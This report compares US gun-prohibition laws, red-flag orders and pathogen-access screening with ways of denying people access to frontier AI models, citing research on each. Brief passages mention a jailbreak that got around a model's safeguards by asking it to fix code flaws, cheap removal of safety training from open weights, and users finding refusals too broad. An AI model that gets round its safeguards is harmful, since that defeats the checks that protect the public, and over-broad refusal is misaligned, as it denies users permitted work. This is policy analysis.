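# Denying individuals access to frontier AI on the model of gun-prohibition laws

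## Ways to keep a tool from a dangerous person

American law tries to keep guns from people who are likely to misuse them while leaving everyone else free to buy one. It denies guns to certain categories of people, such as those with a felony conviction. A court can also take guns from an individual whom a judge finds dangerous, and some states require a licence to buy a gun. AI companies have begun to restrict frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) in similar ways. They ask some users for identity documents, close the accounts of people who break their rules, and limit certain capabilities to users they have approved. Governments have also restricted access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the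 US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Gun law is a natural comparison for denying individuals access to frontier AI, because legislatures have written its rules and researchers have measured what some of them achieve. But withholding an AI model is very different from withholding a gun, and the comparison holds only where the differences do not matter.

### Four kinds of restriction

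Restrictions on who may have a gun fall into four kinds, depending on who has to prove what.

A category ban requires no proof that the person is dangerous. The loss of guns follows automatically from some other fact, often established in court and often years earlier. The main federal example is the Gun Control Act of 1968, and anyone it bars is called a prohibited person. *Identify Prohibited Persons*, a guide from ATF, the federal firearms bureau, lists nine categories: people convicted of an offence punishable by more than a year in prison, people convicted of a domestic violence misdemeanour, fugitives, people under a court order protecting a partner or child from them, unlawful drug users, people who have been committed to a mental institution, people in the country illegally, people dishonourably discharged from the military, and people who have renounced US citizenship. The categories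 are blunt. For example, the rule on convictions in the FBI's *Federal Prohibitors* (2018) depends on the sentence the crime could carry, so it can bar a person who never spent a day in prison. The Act also forbids sellers to supply a gun to anyone on the list.

A red-flag order, usually called an extreme risk protection order in law, is a temporary civil court order that removes guns from a particular person. The state has to show that this person is dangerous now. The order applies to people who could otherwise legally buy and own guns (Connecticut Public, *Legislators Propose Changes To Connecticut 'Red Flag' Law*, 2020). Connecticut passed the first such law in 1999, after a shooting at the state lottery headquarters (WSHU, 2022, reporting on the law's expansion). Its standard of proof (how sure the decision-maker must be) rises as the restriction lengthens (Connecticut General Assembly,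 2022). If two police officers or a prosecutor have probable cause to believe that the person poses a risk of imminent injury, a judge can issue an order lasting up to 14 days. To extend it, the state must prove the risk at a hearing by clear and convincing evidence. By November 2022, another 18 states and the District of Columbia had red-flag laws.

A purchase licence moves the burden of proof to the buyer, who must satisfy an official that he or she qualifies before buying a gun. Applicants who fail to do so get no gun, even if there is no evidence against them. Federal law does not require ordinary buyers to have a licence, but some states do. The closest thing in AI is vetted access, which opens restricted capabilities only to approved users. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 the US government asked OpenAI, the developer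 of ChatGPT, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

A background check is a search of official records, made before a gun sale, for anything that bars the buyer. It enforces the other three kinds of restriction and does not itself show whether the buyer is dangerous. Congress required these checks for sales by licensed dealers in the Brady Act of 1993. The national system that now answers dealers' queries opened on 30 November 1998, and the FBI's *NICS Program Summary* describes its task as telling the dealer immediately whether the federal categories or state law prohibit a sale. Companies that sell access to AI have a rough equivalent in know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify who a customer is and screen for risk.

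The national instant check came thirty years after the federal categories of prohibited gun buyers, so a ban can exist without a good way to enforce it. The effect of such a ban depends on what the seller does when in doubt. A gun dealer with no records to search would sell. Anthropic did the opposite in June 2026, when it was ordered to deny foreign nationals access to two models. CMOtech reported that the company had no reliable way to tell them from other users at the point of access, so it switched both models off for all its customers.

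### How people reach frontier AI, and who could refuse them

Most people use frontier AI through a chat account on a website or app such as ChatGPT or Claude. The developer runs the model on machines it owns or rents and decides who may sign in. It can refuse someone at registration, ask for proof of identity later, or ban the account, which ends that user's access. Anthropic, for example, may ask Claude users for a passport or other government photo ID when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine checks (*Identity verification on Claude*).

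Programmers and businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers, and the developer can refuse access here as well. Irene Solaiman noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that a cloud interface lets the provider track users, watch for risky behaviour and cap the number of requests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a safety framework from the chipmaker Nvidia that combines secret access keys with usage limits and KYC screening for customers who need a lot of output, but gives it no credit for evidence that its containment measures would be sufficient. Unlike the holder of a chat account, an API customer may be a business with thousands of users of its own, whom the developer never deals with directly.

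A third way is to control access to compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Anyone with enough money can rent compute to build a model or run an existing one without going through a developer, and only the cloud company that owns the machines can refuse them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes requiring Amazon, Microsoft and Google to verify any customer above a set amount of compute, ask what the project is, check the name against international watchlists, and turn away customers who remain unverified. The threshold is meant to catch someone training a frontier system, which takes an enormous amount of compute. It would do little about a person who rents a few processors for a weekend to run a finished model.

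The last route is to download the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the model's files (its "weights"), and anyone can run them without permission. After release, the developer can no longer refuse anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that nobody can recall published weights, that their use is harder to monitor, and that users can remove the safeguards more easily. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama model from Meta for less than $200 of compute. Solaiman points out that a developer can still restrict who downloads a model, and that the biggest models need hardware few people own, although people can rent it. In 2024 the US government concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that officials build the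 capacity to monitor the models and act later. Since then the best open-weight models, several of them Chinese, have come closer to the closed ones in capability.

Denying a person access to a chat service limits them only to the extent that the alternatives are closed or worse. Someone who can download a model nearly as capable loses little when they lose their account.

### The harms in view

AI restrictions are aimed mostly at planned violence, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the three call for rather different denials.

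Planned violence is closest to the concerns of gun law, and the two subjects have begun to overlap. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies about chatbots and shootings. Among other things, they asked the companies to stop chatbots from explaining how to buy a gun without a background check, to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms, and to report users who may harm someone to the police. The danger here lies in the person, while the information itself is often ordinary. If anything identifies a dangerous user, it is intent stated over a series of conversations.

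Cyberattacks are harder to prevent by screening what people ask. A model that finds software flaws is useful both to engineers who want to fix them and to intruders who want to exploit them, and both may type the same words. This problem was central to the June directive. As Anthropic understood it, officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards, by asking it to read a body of code and fix the flaws. The company replied that the method had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, that other public models could find them too, and that defenders do such work every day. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the method, but the problem exists whether or not its account is right. When harmless and malicious requests look the same, knowing who is asking becomes more valuable, which is an argument for vetting users over judging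 their messages.

For biological weapons, the worry is that a model could supply expert knowledge that an attacker lacks. Such attackers are very rare, but the possible death toll is very large. A gun law that misses one dangerous buyer in ten may still be well worth having, because each missed buyer can do limited damage, but a screen against biological attackers with the same miss rate might not be good enough. Its designers may accept turning away a great many honest biologists to improve it.

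### An object and a service

After a gun is sold, the dealer has no further part in what happens to it. If a judge later decides that the owner is dangerous, police have to find the gun, and in Connecticut they commonly search the person's home, workplace and vehicle. Hosted AI runs on the provider's machines and people use it over the internet, so the provider handles every request and can monitor use and cut it off. Anthropic received the government's directive at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people, a scale at which no police force could collect guns.

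This gives AI providers options that gun sellers do not have. A gun dealer decides once, at the point of sale, based on records of the buyer's past. An AI provider can admit nearly everyone and judge them by what they then do. OpenAI takes this approach. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems scan users' content and behaviour, trained staff review what those systems flag, and the company revokes access for serious enough breaches. A provider can also train its model to refuse anyone instructions for an attack, without banning the user who asks. A gun has no equivalent safeguard and will fire at whatever it is aimed at. Refusals affect all users, though, and Anthropic concedes that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad.

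Monitoring users also intrudes on their privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and OpenAI's reviewers read the conversations around a flagged message. Gun laws don't require dealers to monitor customers after a sale.

Closing a person's account does not necessarily keep that person off the service. In February 2026 an 18-year-old in British Columbia killed eight people after what the authorities described as months of planning with ChatGPT. AsiaOne reported that OpenAI had closed the attacker's account months earlier and learned of a second one only after the shooting. With open-weight models, developers lack even the control that accounts provide. A downloaded model is in its owner's possession, as a gun is, but anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and if the police seized it the owner could download it again.

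### Companies and the state

When an American is refused a gun, the government has made the decision, even if a shop assistant tells them. A legislature wrote the categories of prohibited people, the FBI runs the background check, and a judge signs the red-flag order. In Connecticut, the person named in the order gets a copy of it and notice of the right to a hearing and a lawyer, and the state has to prove its case.

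Most AI denials are private decisions. The company writes the usage policy, detects the breach, decides on the penalty and hears the appeal. OpenAI describes most enforcement, including bans for violence, as a matter directly between itself and the user. A company can act quickly, on a suspicion that no judge would accept, but users have no built-in recourse to an outside tribunal, and a company can shut people out for reasons other than their conduct. From 12 November 2026, Anthropic's policy makes eligibility depend on where a user is and, for businesses, on who owns them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). This is a category ban without a statute, and outsiders cannot tell exactly whom it covers. In October, users complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that they had lost their accounts after verifying their identity with Russian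 documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) noted that one of them was a paying subscriber in New Zealand and that Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

Critics of hosted AI anticipated this concentration of power. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022), an early case for letting people use models through the cloud without giving them the models themselves, addresses the objection that this arrangement centralises power in developers' hands, and denies that it has to.

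Government involvement does not by itself bring the protections of gun law. The letter Anthropic received in June gave no specifics about the security concern. The company accepts that government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair statutory process, and it does not believe this process met that standard. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after officials and the company had worked for two weeks to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The millions of people who lost access to Fable 5 had no right comparable to the hearing that a gun owner in Connecticut can have within 14 days, although the order was addressed to a company and most of them were not its target.

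The same four questions apply to any of these denials, whether of a gun or a model. Does it reduce harm, or does the person do the same damage by other means? Is it fair to the person denied, who may not know the reason or have anyone independent to appeal to? How often does it miss dangerous people, and how often does it produce false positives, turning away people who would have done no harm or were not legally barred? How easily can someone get around it through a second account, a borrowed name, a downloaded model or a secondary market (any channel that supplies the restricted good outside the sellers who screen buyers)?

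## Gun bans for whole categories of people

Federal law lists the people who may not have a gun in a single subsection, 18 U.S.C. § 922(g). Congress added the nine categories over almost sixty years rather than designing them as a set, mostly in response to whatever was alarming the country at the time. It left hardly any explanation for some of them. Researchers have since tested a few of the bans, which seem to make the people they cover somewhat less violent, but they have much less effect on violence nationwide.

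### How the list grew

The two oldest categories date from 1938, when Congress was worried about organised crime. The Federal Firearms Act of that year barred fugitives and people convicted of a "crime of violence" from receiving guns through interstate commerce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Guns and Drugs* (2026). By 1968 the bar on convicts covered every felony, violent or not. In June of that year, after the murders of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy, Congress passed a crime bill that also barred people it called "mental incompetents", immigrants in the country illegally, veterans with a less than honourable discharge, and Americans who had renounced their citizenship. The Supreme Court later described that provision as "hastily passed, with little discussion, no hearings and no report", which may be why it is hard to find out why Congress considered former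 citizens dangerous.

The Gun Control Act added drug users to the list that October. A presidential commission had reported the year before that addicts stole to pay for their habits. It recommended that states keep guns from addicts, "habitual drunkards" and people with a history of mental disturbance, among others, but Congress left drunkards out of the Act.

Congress added the two domestic-violence categories last. In 1994 it barred people under certain restraining orders from having guns, and in 1996 the Lautenberg Amendment extended the ban to anyone convicted of a domestic violence misdemeanour. *Firearms Prohibitions and Domestic Violence Convictions* (Halstead 2001) explains that the amendment aimed to prevent the use of guns in domestic violence. The ban on felons had missed many abusers, because prosecutors often charge an assault at home as a misdemeanour.

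The federal ban on people under restraining orders applies only if the person had notice of a hearing and a chance to take part in it. The order must also either include a finding of a credible threat to a partner or child or expressly forbid the use of force against that partner or child. An ex parte order, which a judge makes after hearing only one side, therefore does not trigger the ban, although such orders cover the first days after someone asks a court for protection. A neighbouring provision, 922(n), bars people under indictment for a felony from receiving guns, but federal law lets them keep the ones they already have.

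For most of these categories, a court or agency has already made a record for its own purposes, such as a conviction, a commitment to hospital or a dishonourable discharge. The dealer's background check only has to find it. Drug use is the exception, since no court declares anyone a drug user and officials have to infer it from evidence such as a recent conviction or a failed test. The Congressional Research Service counts only 23,211 people listed as drug users in the federal check's own index, though the system refused 10,179 buyers on that ground in 2024. AI companies have no comparable records about their users, so the June 2026 nationality order on Anthropic's models affected every customer.

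### What happened to the people whom sellers refused

To find out whether a ban works, researchers need to compare refused applicants with a group that closely resembles them but whose purchases went through. Comparing prohibited people with everyone else would be misleading, because felons are a greater risk than the average gun buyer whether or not they have a gun.

Wright, Wintemute and Rivara, in *Effectiveness of denial of handgun purchase* (1999), compared people in California who were refused a handgun because of a felony conviction with buyers who had a felony arrest on file but no conviction, and so could buy legally. After adjusting for earlier weapon and violence charges, they found that the buyers were 21% more likely than the refused felons to go on to commit an offence involving a gun (with a margin of error from 8% to 36%), and 24% more likely to go on to commit a violent one.

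If anything, one would expect the convicted group to be more dangerous, so the result is more impressive than its size suggests. But the groups differed in more than whether they got a gun. An arrest at the time of purchase may mean that someone's life is going wrong now, while a conviction may be many years old. Adjusting for the number of past charges does not remove that difference.

Two years later Wintemute and colleagues used a change in California law to make a cleaner comparison. In 1991 the state began refusing handguns to people convicted of a violent misdemeanour in the past ten years, whom federal law bars only if the violence was domestic. *Subsequent criminal activity among violent misdemeanants who seek purchase* (2001) compared 986 people aged 21 to 34 whom the state had refused in 1991 with 787 people of the same ages, with the same kind of record, who had bought a handgun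 in 1989 or 1990. The researchers could follow 1,654 of them for three years.

A third of the whole sample had a new arrest in that time. The gap between the groups was small, with 31.9% of the refused applicants and 34.4% of the buyers arrested for a crime of any kind. After adjustment for age, sex and criminal history, the buyers had a 29% higher rate of arrest for gun crimes or violent crimes, but there was no detectable difference for crimes that involved neither (a ratio of 0.96, well within the margin of error). One would expect this pattern if having the gun mattered. If the refused applicants had been better behaved in general, or if the police had been making fewer arrests overall, the refused applicants should have had fewer arrests for other crimes too.

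The margin of error on the main result is wide, from 4% to 60%. Restated as the effect of refusal, the central figure is a reduction of just over a fifth in gun and violent crime. Later writers round this kind of result up. *Research needs related to firearm rights restoration*, for example, cites Wintemute's work for a 25% reduction. The study also covered slightly different years for the two groups, at a time when crime in California was changing, and arrests miss many crimes. Everyone in the sample had a criminal record and had tried to buy a gun from a licensed shop, which the most determined offenders probably don't do.

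On the other hand, the refused applicants could still get a gun some other way, and some of them surely did. The estimate is the effect that remained after they had done so. Refusing a sale therefore reduced harm even though there were other places to get a gun, which is the most useful finding of the California studies for deciding whether to shut a person out of a service that has substitutes.

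### Domestic abusers

The evidence on domestic abusers comes from state-level data rather than individual applicants. In 2016, Kerri Raissian, a public policy researcher at the University of Connecticut, studied the 1996 misdemeanour ban. The ban was nationwide, but federal courts disagreed for years about which state convictions counted, so it took effect in some places before others. Using that variation and the FBI's homicide reports, she estimated that the law reduced intimate-partner gun homicides of women by about 17%.

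A 2018 study by April Zeoli and colleagues compared homicide rates in 45 states between 1980 and 2013 as the states adopted different laws. Intimate partner homicide was roughly a tenth lower where states barred people under domestic-violence restraining orders from having guns. The reduction was clear only where the law also covered dating partners, whom many of these laws leave out. Bans on everyone with a violent misdemeanour conviction were associated with a reduction of about a quarter, while state bans limited to domestic violence misdemeanours showed no effect.

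That last finding does not necessarily contradict Raissian. Federal law already covered domestic violence misdemeanours in every state, so a state law repeating the ban could add little. The wider bans covered abusers whose convictions did not mention a partner.

Zeoli and colleagues counted killings by any method, so their total would include killings by men who switched to knives after losing their guns. Neither study can show that banned people would have committed the killings that did not happen. States that pass these laws may also fund shelters, train police or prosecute abuse more seriously, and the researchers adjusted for some differences between states but could hardly adjust for all of them.

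RAND, a research institute that grades the evidence on American gun laws, takes these limits into account. Its *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) rates the evidence that state restraining-order bans reduce intimate partner homicide as "moderate", RAND's second-highest grade and a good one by the standards of gun research. *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies* (2020) had given the same grade, and in it the project's leader, Andrew Morral, said that rigorous evidence on most gun policies remained surprisingly limited. Rosanna Smart of RAND repeated the rating in an interview with Governing, a magazine for state and local officials.

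### Why a working ban can leave total violence almost unchanged

The mental-health category shows that a ban can work on the people it covers and still do very little overall. Jeffrey Swanson, a sociologist at Duke University, and colleagues studied around 23,000 people in Connecticut who had been in hospital with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or major depression. Some were barred from having guns, usually because a court had committed them, while others had entered hospital voluntarily and kept their gun rights. Until 2007 the state did not send its mental-health records to the national background-check system, so dealers could not see who was barred. After it began sending them, violent crime fell by about half among patients with a disqualifying mental-health record, a steeper fall than among comparable patients without one.

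That is a large effect, but only about 7% of the patients had such a record. If those patients committed violent crimes at about the same rate as the others, they accounted for about seven of every hundred violent crimes in the group. Halving that number would prevent three or four of the hundred, even if the ban caused the whole fall. Swanson's earlier work attributed only about 4% of all violence to serious mental illness, and 4% of that 4% is fewer than two in every thousand violent crimes across the state.

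For any category ban, the reduction in total harm is the share of harm done by people on the list multiplied by the percentage reduction the ban achieves among them. A ban on a group that does 2% of the harm cannot prevent more than 2% of it, however effective the ban is. Most people who commit a violent crime with a gun were never on the list for mental illness, and a great many were not on it at all.

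*Simulating the bounds of plausibility* models gun bans for high-risk groups in a hypothetical US population. In the simulation, these bans reduced gun homicide by 5% to 10%, even with imperfect enforcement. Reductions of 20% or more required near-perfect coverage and enforcement. Raising gun prices for everyone by 18% to 35% also reduced gun homicide by 5% to 10%. These figures depend on the researchers' assumptions about how violence is spread across the population, so they are best read as a guide to what is plausible.

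Swanson's team later studied about 82,000 people with serious mental illness in two Florida counties. In this group, 62% of arrests for violent gun crime involved people the law already barred from having a gun. Only 28% of those who died by gun suicide had been barred, so almost three in four could have bought a gun legally on the day they died. Better enforcement would help prevent the crimes but do very little about the suicides, which make up most gun deaths.

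The effect of a category ban on AI users would also depend on both the share of dangerous people it covers and how well it is enforced, and that share would probably be smaller than for gun bans. Someone who plans a cyberattack or an act of terrorism has usually not been convicted of one before. A developer could exclude everyone with a relevant conviction, enforce the rule perfectly, and still keep nearly all of its dangerous users.

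### Guns already in the house

Section 922(g) bars prohibited people from possessing guns as well as acquiring them, but the background check happens only when someone buys a gun. Suppose a man buys three rifles legally and is convicted of a felony five years later. From that day he is breaking federal law by keeping them, but he might still have them years later unless somebody goes to his house and takes them.

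It is not rare for people to buy guns legally and later lose the right to own them. Wright and Wintemute, in *Felonious or Violent Criminal Activity That Prohibits Gun Ownership*, followed 7,256 Californians for up to five years after they legally bought handguns in 1991. Some lost the right to own guns through a new conviction, and this was much more likely among buyers who already had a minor criminal record.

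California has gone further than any other state in trying to close the gap. In 2006 it set up the Armed and Prohibited Persons System, a database that matches records of legal gun purchases against new convictions, restraining orders and mental-health findings. In its *APPS Annual Report 2024*, the California Department of Justice called the state the first and only one to monitor gun owners in this way. In recent years the database has listed more than 20,000 people who bought guns lawfully, later lost the right to own them, and have not given them up.

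Clearing the list is slow and expensive. The California Department of Justice (2026) reports that in 2025 its special agents made 26,000 contacts with individuals, closed 8,667 cases and recovered 1,437 guns, or about one for every eighteen contacts. In Ventura County, agents found 37 guns and about 15,000 rounds of ammunition in a single search of one man's home. He had been barred from owning guns after a conviction for carrying a loaded one. The department took a record 10,746 people off the list that year, but names also come off when the ban expires, when the owner dies or when agents establish that the guns have gone elsewhere. The list also gains new names as courts convict more people.

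All of this happens in a state that records who bought which gun. Most states do not, so police there often don't know whether a newly convicted person owns one. A developer that hosts its own AI models does not have this problem. Once people have downloaded a model, however, its developer is worse off than the California agents, who have a list of addresses.

### The same list, applied to anthrax

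Congress has already copied the gun list for another dangerous technology. In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores in the United States, killing five people and making 17 others ill. That October, the USA PATRIOT Act made it a crime for a "restricted person" to possess select agents, the government's term for certain pathogens and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola and ricin.

The definition of a restricted person in section 175b of Title 18 of the U.S. Code largely copies section 922(g). It covers felons, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the country illegally, people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, and people with a dishonourable discharge. Congress left out former citizens and both domestic-violence categories. It made indictment a complete bar, so a scientist facing felony charges has to give up the pathogens at once, while an indicted gun owner can keep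 his guns. Congress also added nationals of countries that the State Department regards as sponsors of terrorism, except U.S. permanent residents, and later added members and agents of terrorist organisations.

A second law, the Bioterrorism Act of 2002, added a screening requirement to the list. No laboratory may let anyone handle a select agent until the FBI has completed a security risk assessment, which includes a fingerprint check and a search of criminal, immigration, mental-health, military and intelligence databases. The Act also instructs the FBI to restrict anyone whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, of knowing involvement with a violent organisation, or of being an agent of a foreign power. Reasonable suspicion requires much less proof than a conviction, and the gun list contains no similar standard.

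The FBI's security risk assessments went badly in the early years, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005). The first assessors were 18 people on loan from the gun background-check system. They had 9,720 applications to deal with by November 2003, and 41% were incomplete or had illegible fingerprints. When the deadline arrived, 3,855 were still open, so the agencies had to grant provisional access to keep important laboratories working. The Defense Department asked for an exemption for 400 employees who already had security clearances, but was refused. The backlog was gone by the middle of 2004.

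Very few applicants fail. By December 2004 the FBI had approved 11,830 people and restricted 72, a rejection rate of 0.6%. Of the 72, 53 had a felony conviction, seven were in the country illegally, and one was restricted as an agent of a foreign power. None was restricted for a link to terrorism. Twenty people appealed and six won, which is a high rate of error for decisions based on official records, although a felon could also win by getting the conviction expunged. The Federal Select Agent Program reports that in 2024 the government approved 4,210 applications and the FBI restricted 18 people. Immigration status was the most common reason, and all four appeals failed. From 2015 to 2023, the FBI restricted between 10 and 30 people each year.

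There are at least two possible explanations for a rejection rate this low, and the figures don't distinguish between them. The list may deter dangerous people from applying, since a laboratory has to register, name its staff and show a legitimate need, and people with felony convictions know the form will ask about them. Or hardly anyone who works with Ebola may be dangerous, and the check may mostly remove people with old convictions or visa problems. The programme reports no illness among the general public from work in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003, but there were very few such cases before then either.

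The FBI eventually concluded that the anthrax letters that prompted the law came from a government scientist who was authorized to work on anthrax for the Army. As far as the public record shows, none of the law's categories would have excluded him in 2001.

The pathogen rule did give the government a complete register of who has legitimate access to each agent, 8,902 people at the end of 2024, and the government repeats the check every three years. A gun owner goes through a check when buying and, in most states, never again. For a company or government thinking of copying the gun list to powerful AI capabilities, the register and the repeated check look more valuable than the categories. But they are feasible only because they cover so few people, about nine thousand scientists with employers, and a popular AI model has far more users.

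### Too broad and too narrow

Critics of section 922(g) object to it for opposite reasons, and both sides have a point. The law uses its categories as a proxy for danger, and legislators chose most of them in 1968 with no data on who went on to commit violence.

One argument that these bans are too broad is that the felony bar treats tax fraud and armed robbery alike and, for most people, lasts for life. The drug category also covers someone who smokes marijuana at weekends. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the drug category does not automatically disarm everyone who regularly uses a controlled substance. The Congressional Research Service notes research suggesting that the link between drugs and gun violence may be limited to particular drugs and to activities such as dealing.

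People barred from having guns because of an old conviction have had almost no way to regain their rights. The Gun Control Act allowed some felons to apply for restoration, and in 1986 Congress extended this to every prohibited person. Six years later it stopped funding reviews of the applications. The Justice Department proposed in 2025 to resume them and expects about a million applications in the first year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice Proposed Rule to Restore Firearms Rights* (2026). The proposed rule would separate prohibited people by how dangerous they are, which Congress never did. People convicted of violent crimes or under a domestic-violence order would normally stay barred, while non-violent felons, people with a dishonourable discharge and former citizens could apply. The department thus seems to accept that many prohibited people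 pose little threat.

The argument that the list of banned categories is too narrow rests on what happens to people who pass the background check. *Individual, firearm, and purchasing characteristics associated with risk of firearm-related violent crime* summarises research that followed Californians who legally bought a handgun in 2001. Buyers with an earlier conviction for an alcohol offence, which does not bar anyone from buying a gun, were two to three times as likely as others to be arrested later for a violent crime. Buyers with an earlier arrest for simple assault were four times as likely. *Importance of categories of crime for predicting future violent crime* found that eight kinds of earlier offence predicted violence in the same group. It argued for a wider ban but warned that arrest records reflect police biases.

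In 2013 the Consortium for Risk-Based Firearm Policy, a group of researchers and advocates, proposed redrawing the list along these lines. *Mental illness and reduction of gun violence and suicide* sets out its recommendations, which include a fairer procedure for restoring rights and temporary bans for people with a violent misdemeanour conviction, people under a temporary domestic-violence order, and people with two or more drink- or drug-driving convictions in five years. The last of these bans would add drinkers with repeated convictions to the list, from which Congress left drinkers out in 1968.

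Adding more categories to the list would not greatly reduce gun deaths either. *Would restricting firearm purchases due to alcohol- and drug-related misdemeanor offenses* simulated barring people with such offences from buying guns and found small reductions in gun deaths. It also raised the objection that the new bans would fall hardest on groups that the police already arrest more often. Each added category covers some dangerous people and a larger number who would never have hurt anyone. Since people outside any one category commit most of the violence, the list would have to be very long to cover most of those who would commit it.

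Some of the most alarming people fall into none of the prohibited categories. *The origins of California's gun violence restraining order law* describes this gap, which the state's legislators were trying to fill. A person loses their guns after an involuntary hospital stay, but the doctors must find that the danger comes from a mental illness, and for many people who threaten others it does not. A domestic-violence order usually depends on the victim asking for it. A man with no convictions, diagnosis or partner can tell his family that he is going to shoot his colleagues and still pass a background check.

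## Red-flag orders against individuals

A red-flag law lets a person's family or the police ask a judge to take away that person's guns temporarily, before they harm themselves or others. *Extreme risk protection orders in King County, Washington* notes that legislatures have typically passed these laws after mass shootings. The evidence that the laws save lives, however, is stronger for suicide.

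### One order from start to finish

If the man lives in Maryland, his wife, another relative, a police officer or a licensed clinician can petition a court for an order against him at any hour. In Florida only the police can petition, while in California his employer and some of his colleagues can too.

In practice, police file most petitions. *Extreme risk protection order use in six US states* (Barnard, Betz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 6,634 petitions filed up to mid-2020, about 90% of them by police. Families were most involved in Maryland, where partners filed almost a third of petitions. Clinicians there filed so few that the researchers withheld the number to protect the people involved.

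The petition describes what the man did. About half of the petitions in the six states reported threats against other people, and 44% reported suicidal threats or plans; some reported both. More than a third mentioned unlawful or reckless use of a gun. A judge reads the petition, usually without the man present, and can issue an emergency order. The order lasts up to seven days in Maryland, up to 21 in California and up to 14 in the other four states.

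The man must then hand over his guns, and he cannot buy another while the order lasts. The police or a licensed dealer keeps the guns. Among petitions that gave the number of guns, the median was two, though one person had 700. When police in Connecticut came to collect the guns, they took 55% of the people under orders to a hospital emergency department, according to *Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States* (Swanson, Zeoli and colleagues, 2024). These visits are also risky, because officers are trying to disarm someone whom a judge has just found dangerous.

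A full hearing follows, usually within a few weeks. The man can attend and bring a lawyer, but of the six states only Colorado provides one. The state has to show that he is still dangerous. Judges granted 77.5% of the final orders in the six states. A final order lasts up to a year in most states, up to six months in Vermont and, since September 2020, up to five years in California. The man can ask the court to reconsider before the order expires. When it expires, he is eligible to get his guns back unless a judge has renewed it. The order is civil, so it carries no criminal penalty unless he violates it.

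### Where the orders exist and how often people use them

Twenty-two states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands now have a red-flag law, according to UC Davis Health (2026). Only five states had one before 2018. Eight more passed one that year, after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, raised interest in the idea (Ballotpedia's *Extreme risk protection order laws by state*). Maine is the latest, after 63% of voters supported one in a November 2025 referendum.

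Six states have outlawed red-flag orders, and legislators in three more were considering bans in 2026. Under some of the newer bans, officials who enforce an order can face fines or criminal charges.

States with red-flag laws use them at very different rates. Maryland had about one petition a month for every 100,000 residents during the period Barnard and colleagues studied, fifteen times California's rate. Use also varies within states. *Assessment of Extreme Risk Protection Order Use in California* (Pallin, Schleimer and colleagues, 2020) counted 1,076 people under orders in the first four years of the state's law and found large differences between counties. In Illinois, only about half the counties have ever reported a petition.

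In Colorado, 37 of the 64 counties declared themselves "2nd Amendment sanctuaries" and said they would not enforce the state's new red-flag law. *Colorado's first year of extreme risk protection orders* reports that 24% of those counties had at least one petition in 2020, against 48% of the others. The gap in petitions per resident was smaller, at 1.52 per 100,000 in the sanctuary counties and 2.05 in the others, so the declarations did not stop people from using the law. Judges granted 85% of the petitions that police filed and only 15% of those from family or household members.

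Petitions for red-flag orders rose by 59% in 2023 across the states with these laws, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Firearm Injury Prevention. But most of the research covers earlier years, when orders were rare, which limits the effects it could have detected.

### Suicide, and how lethal the means are

Guns account for about 5% of suicide attempts in the United States and about half of suicide deaths. Roughly nine in ten people who attempt suicide with a gun die, compared with about one in ten across all other methods. Most survivors do not later die by suicide. An order that takes away someone's gun could therefore save their life even if they still made an attempt.

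Jeffrey Swanson, whose research on mental-health records in Connecticut showed the limits of category bans, has led much of the work on how many lives the orders save. Nobody had compared people under orders with similar people who kept their guns, so Swanson's team based its estimates on the deaths that occurred. Its first study, in 2017, covered 762 people under Connecticut orders between 1999 and 2013. Of these, 21 died by suicide, six of them with a gun.

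Miller, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Updated Estimate of the Number of Extreme Risk Protection Orders*, laid out the method and reran it with newer data. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Turn deaths into attempts. If a method kills 90% of those who use it, six deaths imply about seven attempts. If it kills about 1%, a single death implies almost 80. Adding up all the methods gives 187 attempts.
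2. Assume that the same people would have made the same 187 attempts if they had kept their guns.
3. Assume that some share of those attempts would have involved a gun. A share of 28% gives 52 gun attempts and 47 deaths. The other 135 attempts would have caused about eight deaths, for a total of 55.
4. Subtract the 21 people who did die. That leaves 34 deaths averted, or one for every 22 orders.

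In general, let N be the number of orders, A the number of attempts, D the number of people who died, and p the share of attempts that would have involved a gun. If g is the fatality rate of guns and r the average fatality rate of the other methods, then:

orders per death averted = N ÷ (A × [p × g + (1 − p) × r] − D)

In the Connecticut example g is 0.90 and r is about 0.06. If the two were equal, taking away the gun would save nobody.

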